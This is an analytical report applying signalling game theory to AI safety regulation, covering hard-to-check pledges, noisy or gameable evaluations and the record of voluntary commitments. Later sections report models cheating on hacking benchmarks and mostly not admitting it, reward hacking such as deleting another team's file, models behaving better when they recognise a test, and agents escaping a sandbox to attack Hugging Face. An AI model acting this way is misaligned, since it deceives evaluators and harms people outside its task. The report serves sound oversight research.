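Regulators sometimes learn a little about work they can't audit, through a job advertisement, a conference talk or a remark by a former employee. Hertzendorf (1993), in *I'm Not a High-Quality Firm -- But I Play One on TV*, studies a similar problem in advertising. A firm can signal the quality of its product through its price, which consumers see exactly, and through its advertising, which they see only in part. No separating equilibrium uses both signals. If the price already proves that the product is good, consumers who see no advertisements will assume they missed them by chance, so the firm can stop advertising without harming its reputation. Firms advertise only when price is unrelated to quality, and then a low-quality firm can exploit consumers' incomplete view of advertising by partly imitating a high-quality one.

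Evaluations are like the price in this model, and hard-to-check commitments are like the advertising. If outside testing is long enough to distinguish safe developers from unsafe ones, a safe developer gains nothing by spending on such commitments as well. Like risk reports, they are useful as signals only when testing is too short to do this. A safe developer that spends heavily on internal safety work after passing a conclusive test probably does so because it values the work.

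*A Game Theory Model of Celebrity Endorsements* (Hertzendorf, 1996) contains a small numerical example. Half of firms are good, and each consumer watches one commercial picked at random from those on air, which include one from somebody else. Suppose good firms buy one commercial each and bad firms buy none. A consumer who sees the firm's commercial knows that the firm is good. A consumer who doesn't see it still gives the firm a one-in-three chance of being good, because half of a good firm's audience misses its commercial. If good firms bought two commercials each, two thirds of their consumers would see one, and consumers who saw neither would lower that chance to one in four.

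Both outcomes are equilibria, and refinements based on unexpected signals don't rule out either. A consumer sees either one of the firm's commercials or none, and neither is unexpected. Similarly, a regulator that finds no trace of internal safety work can't tell whether the developer has cut the work or the work has just stayed out of view. Looking harder can remove this ambiguity. If consumers watched two commercials and only one on air belonged to someone else, they would always see at least one of a good firm's commercials, so seeing none would prove that the firm was bad.

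A firm can also make each commercial more informative by hiring an expensive star, so that consumers who see it only once can tell the firm has spent a lot. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be hiring a famous critic to run its safety team, since a single headline would make the expense known. But Hertzendorf finds that as consumers miss more of a firm's commercials, the firm tends to buy more air time and doesn't necessarily spend more on stars.

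### When nobody knows how much breaking a promise would hurt

A regulator may be able to see whether a developer breaks a safety pledge without knowing how strongly that pledge binds the developer. For example, one company's board would dismiss a chief executive who broke the pledge, while another's would do nothing. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, asks whether a party gains anything from being more strongly bound when the strength of its commitment is hidden.

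In Li's main example, a borrower offers an interest rate, an investor decides how much to lend, and the borrower then either repays or defaults. A borrower that defaults loses its endowment, and only the borrower knows how large that endowment is. If the investor could see the endowment, a borrower with more to lose could credibly promise a higher rate and attract a larger loan. When endowments are hidden, a borrower with little to lose can make the same offer and then default.

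Suppose four fifths of borrowers are strong and would lose more than 0.3 by defaulting, while the rest are weak and would lose only 0.1. In one equilibrium, all of them offer 50% interest and the investor, allowing for defaults, lends each 0.2. Each unit lent is worth 2 to the borrower, so each loan is worth 0.4. Strong borrowers repay 0.3 and keep 0.1, while weak borrowers default, lose 0.1 and keep 0.3.

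The intuitive criterion rules this out. If a borrower offered slightly less than 20%, an investor who was sure of repayment would lend slightly less than 0.2. A weak borrower would lose by making this offer, because it would get a smaller loan and gain nothing from a lower rate that it won't pay. A strong borrower would gain, because it would keep about 0.16 instead of 0.1. The investor must therefore conclude that the borrower is strong, and the original equilibrium fails.

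Li proves that the same argument rules out every equilibrium in which some types keep a promise and others break it. The only outcome left is pooling, where all types offer the terms that the weakest would honour. In the example, everyone offers about 9% and keeps about 0.083. This remains an equilibrium because a weak borrower would gain at least as much as a strong one from any other offer, so the investor can always attribute such an offer to a weak borrower. The D1 refinement gives the same result.

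Li also considers penalties that compensate nobody, such as a statutory fine on a government agency that fails to pay a supplier. The conclusion still holds if the supplier doesn't randomise. This case is the closest to a regulator fining a developer for breaking a pledge. If the result applied fully to AI, every developer would pledge only what the least reliable one would honour. A strong board would then earn a developer no extra trust if the regulator couldn't see how strong the board was.

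The result probably applies only partly to AI developers. In Li's model, keeping a promise costs every type the same, and types differ only in what they lose by breaking it. But a safe developer would do much of the promised work anyway. If keeping a pledge costs a safe developer 1, while an unsafe one would break it and expect a penalty of 3, the pledge has the same cost ratio as a week of testing. Several such pledges could separate safe developers from unsafe ones.

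Li's game is also played only once. Li notes that earlier models of repeated relationships lead to the opposite conclusion, because the parties keep their promises to preserve the relationship. AI developers have such a relationship with their regulators, though it would restrain them less if they expected enormous profits from breaking a promise.

The result also depends on the choice of refinement. In the example, the investor and both types of borrower do better with the 50% offer than with the 9% offer, so a refinement that compares whole equilibria, such as undefeated equilibrium, is unlikely to select the 9% outcome. Li's result is most convincing for two developers that care equally about safety but differ in how firmly their boards, contracts or staff bind them to their commitments.

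### What a hard-to-check commitment can still do

A developer can make hidden accountability informative by showing the regulator what binds it. Boleslavsky and Shadmehr (2025), in *Signaling with Commitment*, study an organisation that commits to a procedure before it knows which cases will arise. Outsiders can see the procedure and each decision, but not the merits of each case. Their main example is the handling of internal complaints, but the same reasoning applies to decisions about releasing AI models.

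Suppose a developer will consider 100 launches, of which 60 are safe and 40 dangerous. The regulator opposes a launch unless it is at least 80% likely to be safe. A developer that can't bind itself goes ahead with all 100, and the regulator opposes every one because only 60% are safe. Now suppose the developer binds itself to a procedure that stops 25 of the dangerous launches. Of the remaining 75, 60 are safe, which is 80%, so the regulator opposes none. The developer gives up a quarter of its launches, which is worthwhile if opposition would have destroyed more than a quarter of each launch's value.

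The procedure changes what the developer does and makes each launch informative, even though the regulator never examines a model. It still lets 15 dangerous launches go ahead, which is the most the regulator will tolerate. It works only if the developer can't override it, so a release committee that the chief executive can dismiss at will is not enough. Boleslavsky and Shadmehr suggest that institutions, contracts, reputation or the choice of personnel can provide this kind of commitment.

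A pledge can also make a later breach more likely to be detected, by setting a specific standard. If a developer promises not to use a model internally until a named test is complete, an employee with one dated document can prove that it broke the promise. Even someone with all the developer's records couldn't prove that it broke a promise to "take safety seriously".

A breach is also more likely to come out if more people know about it. Suppose each of them independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that it comes out is then about 3% if three executives know and 30% if 36 employees know, which is enough to deter a false claim in the earlier example. In practice the chances aren't independent, because shares in the company give everyone the same reason to keep quiet. Even so, a pledge that many people must help to carry out is harder to break secretly than one that depends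 on a few executives.

Finally, a commitment that nobody can check today may become checkable later. Suppose a developer keeps full logs of how it uses its models internally, and there is a 50% chance that an outside assessor will eventually get access to them. If an assessor with access would find a breach 60% of the time, the overall chance of detection is 30%. That chance can deter a breach only if the developer expects a later penalty to still hurt and the logs are hard to alter. A promise to keep such logs is therefore worth more to a regulator if an outsider holds a copy from the start.

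## What if the checkable evaluation is noisy or can be gamed?

A regulator that can't rely on promises has to rely on evaluations, and this report has so far assumed that those are exact. A developer that paid for enough repairs always passed, and the score in the fixed-budget illustration measured just what it was meant to measure. In a real test, chance can make a careful developer's model fail or a careless developer's model pass. A developer that knows what the test checks can also prepare for it.

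### A costly signal followed by a noisy grade

In *Market signaling with grades*, Daley and Green (2014) study a sender that can use a costly signal and also receives a grade, a result that depends partly on the sender's type and partly on chance. Kellogg Insight, a business school's magazine, lists bond ratings, seller ratings and product reviews as examples of such grades.

Adding a spot check to the running example shows what a grade changes. The developer first chooses how many weeks of outside testing to undergo, at a cost of 1 per week if it is safe and 3 if it is unsafe. The regulator then runs its own short check, which costs the developer nothing. Safe developers pass it 90% of the time and unsafe ones 10%. Full trust is still worth 12, and half of developers are safe.

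Under least-cost separation, safe developers test for 4 weeks and unsafe ones don't test. The regulator is then certain which developers are safe before the spot check, so it ignores the result. If a developer that tested for 4 weeks fails the check, the regulator attributes the failure to chance.

Now suppose a developer stops at 3 weeks. Without the spot check, a regulator applying D1 would conclude that the developer was unsafe, because an unsafe developer needed a reward of only 9 to make stopping there worthwhile, while a safe one needed 11. With the check, the reward also depends on the result. If the regulator is 84% sure beforehand that the developer is safe, a pass raises that to 98% and a failure cuts it to 36%. A safe developer will probably pass, so it can expect a reward of about 11, which is enough. An unsafe developer will probably fail, so it can expect only about 5. It could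 expect the 9 it needs only if the regulator were 96% sure beforehand that it was safe.

The safe developer is now more easily tempted by the shorter test, so under D1 the regulator must attribute that test to a safe developer and trust a developer that stops at 3 weeks. Safe developers therefore stop early, and the separating equilibrium fails.

Daley and Green prove that this happens when the grade is informative enough relative to the spread of signalling costs between types. For a pass-or-fail check in the running example, the condition is:

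(unsafe pass rate)² / safe pass rate + (unsafe failure rate)² / safe failure rate > cost ratio

The left side equals 1 for a useless check, which both types pass equally often. For the 90% check it is 0.01/0.9 + 0.81/0.1, or about 8.1, which is above the cost ratio of 3. For a check that is right 75% of the time, the left side is about 2.3, which is below the cost ratio. The two types would still separate in that case, with 4 weeks of testing and a grade that the regulator ignores.

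### What replaces separation

When the spot check is 90% accurate, only partial pooling survives the D1 criterion. Safe developers test for about 1.2 weeks, and 39% of unsafe developers do the same. The regulator is then 72% sure that a developer that has tested is safe. A good grade on the spot check raises this to 96%, and a bad grade lowers it to 22%. Safe developers end up with 9.4 on average instead of 8, because they rely partly on the grade to show that they are safe.

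The regulator ends up knowing less than it did without the check. Of 60 developers, 30 are safe and about 12 unsafe ones imitate them. About 27 safe developers and one imitator pass the spot check, while 3 safe developers and the other imitators fail. Four weeks of testing would have identified all 60 correctly. *Informative tests in signaling environments* (Weksler and Zik, 2022) reaches the same conclusion about Spence's job market, where an employer that cares only about information does best not to run a test.

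That advice applies only if the costly signal can separate the types. If outside testing is capped at 3 weeks, a regulator without a spot check is only 75% sure of each of the 40 developers and can't tell which 10 or so are imitators. A spot check can identify most of them, so it is well worth having when outside testing is too short to separate the types.

The share of safe developers now matters in a way that it didn't before:

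| Developers that are safe | Safe type's testing and payoff without the check | Safe type's testing and payoff with the check | Unsafe developers that imitate when there is a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 weeks, keeps 8 | 1.2 weeks, keeps 9.4 | 13% |
| 50% | 4 weeks, keeps 8 | 1.2 weeks, keeps 9.4 | 39% |
| 90% | 4 weeks, keeps 8 | no testing, keeps 11.3 | nobody tests |
| 99.9% | 4 weeks, keeps 8 | no testing, keeps 11.99 | nobody tests |

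Above 72%, nobody tests and the regulator relies on the check alone. Without an informative grade, D1 made safe developers spend 4 on testing even if only one developer in a thousand was unsafe. With one, that spending disappears as the unsafe share falls to zero, which Daley and Green describe as resolving a long-standing paradox. A regulator that mostly trusts the industry can therefore expect little voluntary testing under D1 too, if it has a good check of its own.

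Kellogg Insight illustrates this with car warranties. Honda offers a less generous warranty than Hyundai, although reviewers rate their latest cars as similarly reliable. Green attributes this to Honda's reputation, which already does much to convince buyers that its cars are reliable. Under older signalling models, both companies would offer as much cover as possible. Green also expects students at business schools that hide grades from employers to spend more on other signals. By the same logic, AI developers would spend more on visible gestures if a regulator kept its test results from the people whose trust the developers want.

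### Which mistakes a test should avoid

A test can wrongly fail safe developers or wrongly pass unsafe ones, and the two mistakes affect signalling differently. Weksler and Zik isolate these effects by studying signals that cost both types the same, such as a donation. Such a signal can't separate the types here on its own, but it can when a test follows it.

Suppose safe developers always pass the regulator's test and unsafe ones pass half the time. A safe developer can prove it is safe by giving 6 to a fund for safety research before the test. An unsafe developer that copied the donation would collect 12 if it passed and nothing if it failed, an average of 6, which only recovers the donation. So only safe developers donate, and the regulator can tell which developers are safe.

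Now the regulator adds a distinction to the test. Of the safe developers, 80% earn the distinction and 20% get an ordinary pass. Unsafe developers can't earn it; half get an ordinary pass and half fail. The new test is more informative than the old one. But a developer's reputation before the test now matters only if the developer gets an ordinary pass, which is more likely for unsafe developers. They therefore have more to gain from a donation that improves their reputation. Under D1, the regulator then treats any donation as a sign that the developer is unsafe, so nobody donates. With 60 developers, half of them safe, the regulator sees 24 distinctions, 15 failures and 21 ordinary passes. It can't tell which six of those 21 developers are safe.

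Weksler and Zik prove that in such a case a receiver can prefer the less informative test whatever its prior. They also compare tests that are mirror images, such as one that passes 90% of safe developers and 40% of unsafe ones, and one that passes 60% and 10%. Without signalling, the better choice depends on the prior. With signalling, the test that fails fewer safe developers is always better, because its failures are more informative than its passes, which encourages safe developers to signal.

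Two limitations call for caution before applying this to AI. First, complete separation requires a test that never fails a safe developer. If the pass-or-fail test wrongly failed one safe developer in a hundred, a developer that donated would be only 83% likely to be safe, and with a prior of one half, about one in five unsafe developers would donate. Second, the information can be very expensive. If unsafe developers passed the test 99% of the time, it would still separate the types, but safe developers would have to donate 11.88 of the 12 they stood to gain.

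### When the regulator tests after seeing the signal

Weksler and Zik's regulator announces its test in advance and sticks to it. A regulator with few staff is more likely to look at what a developer has done and then decide how closely to examine it. *Testing the sender* (Figueroa and Guadalupi, 2020) models an employer that chooses its test this way, and finds that the outcome depends on whether a better first impression leads the employer to test more or less thoroughly.

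For example, suppose clearance is worth 12, and a thorough check costs the regulator a tenth as much as a wrong decision. Safe developers pass the check 90% of the time and unsafe ones 10%. A regulator that weighs both kinds of wrong decision equally will refuse clearance without running the check if it thinks a developer is less than 20% likely to be safe. It will run the check if it thinks the likelihood is between 20% and 80%, and clear the developer without one if it is higher.

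| Change in the regulator's treatment | Worth to a safe developer | Worth to an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| From refusal to a thorough check | 10.8 | 1.2 |
| From a thorough check to clearance without one | 1.2 | 10.8 |

Suppose a visible gesture costs safe and unsafe developers 2 each. If the gesture leads to a check, only a safe developer will find it worth making, whereas if it prevents a check, only an unsafe developer will. Figueroa and Guadalupi show that the types separate at least partly when better impressions lead to more effective tests, but that pooling is the only plausible outcome when better impressions crowd out testing.

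This is awkward for AI regulation, where the reward is often lighter scrutiny. If a regulator stops examining developers once they have published an impressive safety policy, unsafe developers have the most reason to publish one. The regulator would learn more by using such signals to decide which developers to test early.

### Faking the result

In the cases so far, the developer could not influence the grades. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) considers a test whose inputs the agent can secretly alter. Its main example is car emissions. Some manufacturers installed defeat devices, software that cut a vehicle's emissions during official tests and let them rise again on the road.

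In their model, falsifying a result costs more the further it is from the truth. The regulator can use this by setting the pass mark above the standard it wants. Suppose a developer deserves clearance if its true safety score is at least 50 out of 100, clearance is worth 12, and each point of exaggeration costs 0.6. Any developer would then be willing to exaggerate by up to 20 points, so a pass mark of 50 would let through developers with true scores as low as 30. With a mark of 70, exaggerating enough to pass would cost developers below 50 more than clearance is worth. Those between 50 and 70 would still exaggerate and pass, so the regulator would clear exactly the developers that deserve it.

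Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification, and they prove that the best test has to induce it. So a developer that inflated its score isn't necessarily unsafe. If the pass mark is 70, for example, a developer that deserves clearance with a true score of 60 has to inflate its score to get it.

If exaggeration costs only 0.2 a point, developers will exaggerate by up to 60 points, and the regulator would need a pass mark of 110. The best it can do is set the mark at 100 and remove the incentive to exaggerate in another way. A developer with a true score of 45 would come out 1 ahead after paying 11 to reach 100. If the regulator clears one in twelve of the developers that show a score of 45, that developer gains the same 1 on average without exaggerating. But the regulator would find it hard to explain to the public why it had knowingly cleared a model that fell short.

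When falsification costs are lower still, even developers with top scores must face some chance of rejection. Once falsification costs nothing, the regulator learns nothing from the score alone, and the test is useful only if the regulator can detect falsification. A regulator that can see how much a developer has exaggerated will mark the score down accordingly, which gives developers less reason to exaggerate. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that detection helps most when falsification costs little.

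Falsification could cost an AI developer almost nothing. If a model can tell from a task's wording or setting that it is a test, it may behave better than it does with customers, even if nobody at the company planned this. The developer wouldn't have to pay for a defeat device or persuade its engineers to keep one secret. Raising the pass mark doesn't help against a model that behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. The regulator would need tests that look like ordinary use, or records of ordinary use to compare with the test results. An outside assessor with enough access could obtain those records.

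### When skill at gaming varies

Perez-Richet and Skreta assume that the regulator knows how costly falsification is. Frankel and Kartik's earlier paper *Muddled Information* (2019) does not make that assumption. As Weksler and Zik summarise it, senders differ in both their real quality and their ability to signal, and some information is almost always lost.

Suppose developers have a true safety score of 40 or 60, and half of each group are skilled at preparing models for tests. If little depends on the result, skilled developers add 10 points:

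| Developer | True score | Score when little is at stake | Score when much is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless, unskilled | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Careless, skilled | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Careful, unskilled | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Careful, skilled | 60 | 70 | 80 |

When little is at stake, the regulator can still identify careful developers, because they all score at least 60. When more depends on the test and developers that are good at tests add 20 points to their scores, a 60 could come from a careless developer with that skill or a careful one without it. The regulator therefore learns less from the same test when the result is more valuable. If every developer were equally skilled at tests, they would all add the same amount and the regulator could subtract it.

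The regulator can reduce this muddle by reacting less strongly to scores. In later work that Weksler and Zik also describe, Frankel and Kartik find that a receiver does best by committing in advance to respond less strongly than each result would justify by itself. The commitment is hard to keep, because once the regulator has the scores, it will want to use all the information they contain. Ball (2021) finds that less informative scoring can also leave the receiver better informed, because it changes how much senders distort their behaviour.

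### How reliable are current tests of AI models?

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 leading models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs individually. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average. But 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution, so the models really solved only 26.1% of the exercises. Some models' pass rates were up to five times their real solve rates. Earlier audits by other groups found far less cheating. One by NIST, the US standards agency, found it in 0.3% of logs from a similar benchmark.

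The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and stated that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight models still got some passes by cheating, and four cheated more under stricter instructions. Auditing each run works better because it lets the evaluator discount false passes in the way Perez-Richet and Skreta recommend.

The cheating in this study looks more like noise that arises in training, and can push a score either way, than a developer's attempt to mislead a regulator. These exercises measure hacking ability, and cheating made the models look more dangerous than they were, whereas a developer seeking lighter scrutiny would want to understate that ability.

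A regulator would learn little about a developer's commitment from a safety score that mostly reflected general capability, since a rich unsafe developer can buy capability. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether five leading models broke the rules in hacking exercises. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five did, and that most did not admit it when questioned. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that the tendency to cheat was unrelated to capability, and that the researchers attributed it to how developers train and align their models. Five models are too few to establish this, but if the researchers are right, a test for cheating measures something that a developer's safety choices can affect.

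The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, compares more models. Its test of reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job, covers 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 settings, with each variant run five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

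| Model or group | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The large gaps are too big to be chance, but some of the small ones may be due to chance. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The best Gemini 4 model, at 8.0%, is just above that range but has its own margin of error, so Claude's lead over it is uncertain.

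These figures are better evidence about individual models than about the companies that make them. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which is most of the table's range, and Anthropic's range from 4.1% to 14.1%. A company's willingness to keep up its safety work in private is unlikely to vary that much from one of its models to the next. The ranking also depends on which hazard is tested. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Customers also dislike agents that cheat, so even a developer with no interest in safety has a commercial reason to train them not to.

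Low rates of cheating are still good news if they carry over to more serious situations. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that they do, and Faisal cites research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. But behaviour also depends on the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, some of which could see what their teammates had submitted. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem, without teammates' work to look at, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A model could therefore earn a good grade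 when tested alone but cheat more in a team.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking benchmark escaped their isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal writes that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Less than five months later, an OpenAI model had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table. The company may have fixed much of the problem, or the 25 scenarios may not resemble the conditions that produced the attack, but we can't tell which from these two results.

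Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, which should make the test harder to prepare for. It also pays for its public tests, though it sells private evaluations to AI developers. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) explored the effects of secrecy by simulating six AI companies that divided their budgets between research, safety and product work over 40 rounds, while 13 benchmarks scored them and 51 groups of customers chose between them. Private benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction in most cases but widened it in a few, because they also changed which abilities earned credit. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses. The hypothesis that secrecy can widen the gap is worth testing because a regulator could easily assume that secret tests are better.

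### Does AI make safety evidence cheap for every developer?

AI tools can now write a safety case, prepare for an audit and look for faults before an evaluator does. If these tools cut costs by the same proportion for safe and unsafe developers, safe developers can still distinguish themselves at no extra expense. This becomes harder if the tools cut costs by a larger proportion for unsafe developers.

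Vaccari shows that how developers pay for the tools also matters. A membership fee can let weaker senders blend in with stronger ones. But when providers with the same technology compete, the fee falls to zero, senders pay only for the computing power they use, and signals reveal every sender's type. Leading AI developers are already in a similar position because they own the tools, so using them to write reports costs only computing power and staff time.

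Suppose, as before, that a detailed risk report costs a safe developer 2 and an unsafe one 3. If each uses its own AI to write the report, it spends 0.2 on computing power, plus 0.3 on staff checks if it is safe or 0.5 if it is unsafe. A report then costs a safe developer 0.5 and an unsafe one 0.7. Imposing a cost of 12 on an imitator now takes about 17 reports instead of 4, and these cost the safe developer 8.6 instead of 8. The regulator can still tell the types apart, but the safe developer is slightly worse off and someone has to read the extra reports. Vaccari also finds full information alongside wasted effort. If unsafe developers stopped checking their reports and the regulator didn't notice, their cost per report would fall to 0.2 and the regulator could no longer use the reports to tell the types apart.

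Smaller developers may have to buy their tools, in which case the seller's interests matter. A seller can profit from making its product more useful to weaker customers, because stronger ones must then buy more help to stay ahead. Vaccari also finds that a higher minimum amount of supervised testing can leave the receiver knowing less. In some cases, the higher minimum leads a monopoly seller to switch from serving strong customers who stand out to serving weak ones who blend in.

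This risk disappears once the supervised test is long enough on its own to deter unsafe developers from imitating safe ones. In the running example, that takes 4 weeks. Written evidence is then no longer needed for deterrence, so it doesn't matter how easily AI can produce it. This holds only as long as AI tools can't also help an unsafe developer pass the supervised test.

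## What does the record of voluntary commitments show?

If nobody can check a promise, an unsafe developer can make it as easily as a safe one and break it without penalty. Hard-to-check commitments should therefore fail more often than checkable ones and be less useful for telling safe developers from unsafe ones. AI companies made several prominent safety promises in 2023, and enough time has passed to compare those promises with what the companies did.

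### Eight promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made the same eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models in search of faults (red-teaming) and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept these commitments.

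Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. They searched documents each company had published up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence that the company had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. Meta, for example, earned the point on protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

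The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Anthropic second with 80%, while Apple came last with 13%. The table gives the average score for each commitment, separating the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, from the other ten.

| Commitment | All 16 companies | Six Forum members | Ten others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made media | 92% | 100% | 88% |
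| Public reporting | 64% | 81% | 54% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 75% | 43% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 83% | 35% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% | 27% |
| Third-party reporting of flaws | 34% | 75% | 10% |
| Model-weight security | 17% or 23% | 44% | 0% or 10% |

(The two figures for weight security differ over Palantir, which gets nothing in the study's text and full marks in its table.)

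The commitment to guard model weights, which outsiders can hardly check, has the lowest score. This fits the prediction about reliability, but the study measures what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any. A company might also keep quiet about its security to avoid helping thieves. Hard-to-check commitments would therefore tend to score badly even if every company kept them.

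Third-party reporting is a fairer test because a company that offers a reward for finding flaws needs to publicize it to attract anyone. Eight of the 16 companies still scored zero. The promise was easy to check, but for more than a year no official checked it and no penalty followed, so companies could neglect it as safely as a promise that was hard to check.

The highest score, for marking AI-made media, is also less impressive than it looks, because half of the companies made no audio or visual models and mostly got the points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

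The record gives some support to the prediction that checkable commitments distinguish developers better. The gap between Forum members and the other companies is widest for third-party reporting, at 65 percentage points, followed by red-teaming, at 50. All 16 companies described what their models could do, as any company selling a product would, so that indicator did not distinguish between them. However, weight security also has a gap of at least 34 points, even though it is hard to check. The groups also differ in more than their attitude to safety. Forum members include the developers of the most capable models, whereas some of the other companies barely develop models and had little to test or guard.

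The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, signing was easier for them because they had less to change, and a signal depends on that kind of difference. But the later signers could also sign the same text without changing anything.

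### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

In July 2023, the month it signed the White House commitments, OpenAI also made a much more specific promise. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems far more intelligent than people. The company said it would give this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the next four years.

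The promise had a number and a deadline, but outsiders could not see how OpenAI used its chips. The promise also left open whether the team would get its share evenly over time or mostly at the end. Because "to date" fixed the amount in July 2023, that amount would become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the total grew. If the total grew tenfold, a fifth of the old total would be 2% of the new one.

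The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that it never got close to 20% and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI said it closed the team because it was integrating the work more deeply across its research. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do.

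Nobody outside OpenAI can prove that it broke its promise, because the four years end in July 2027 and the company may already have spent the promised amount on some kind of safety research elsewhere. The pledge didn't require OpenAI to publish a figure, so what the public knows about the shortfall came from people who had worked there or knew the team. An unsafe developer could have made the same announcement in 2023, since the announcement required no spending and the spending it promised would come later, where outsiders couldn't see it.

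OpenAI's top score in the White House study covers all of 2024, including the months after it disbanded the team. The company lost the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, but so did every other company except Google and Inflection. A regulator relying on the overall score would have learned almost nothing about the event Leike considered so serious.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

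Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote in the original text that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if a model's abilities outran the company's safety procedures.

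Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always allowed exceptions, which Williams and Freund trace through successive versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, had a broader exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. This clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund think the company failed to correct the widespread impression that the promise was binding.

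On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise. It mainly argued that the danger depends on what all leading developers do, and that if it stopped while others carried on, less responsible companies could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. In a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost quotes, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

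Another of its reasons bears on signalling. Under the old policy, Anthropic itself had to determine whether a model had reached the next danger level, and finding that it had would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. A pledge is supposed to penalize dishonesty, but this one gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached that level.

The new policy contains some firm commitments, including one to maintain existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. More demanding safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised a report on overall risk every three to six months and a public list of safety goals that it says are not "hard commitments". By July, it had revised the policy four more times and published marked-up copies showing the changes (Anthropic, 2026).

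Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met at least one of its new goals early, on 6 October. The goal, set in February with a deadline of January 2027, was to build an internal method for finding ways around its weapons filters that would do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it paid to look for them. The goal was specific, and its wording and date are easy to confirm, but Anthropic chose it and assessed the result itself.

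Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments with the February change, and that some concluded laboratories' safety commitments were worthless. Many now expected the company to make some effort on safety but nothing that would much interfere with its business. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, describes why critics expect the same of the industry in general. Leading developers must earn a return on enormous investments, and a loss of reputation may be a small penalty compared with the more than 7 trillion dollars that Goldman Sachs expects to be spent on AI over five years.

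The criticism grew sharper in November, as Anthropic prepared to list its shares. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The main charge, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), is that the company warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and they can agree that Anthropic's words and actions don't match without agreeing on what a safe developer would do. They were also judging the company mostly from the public record.

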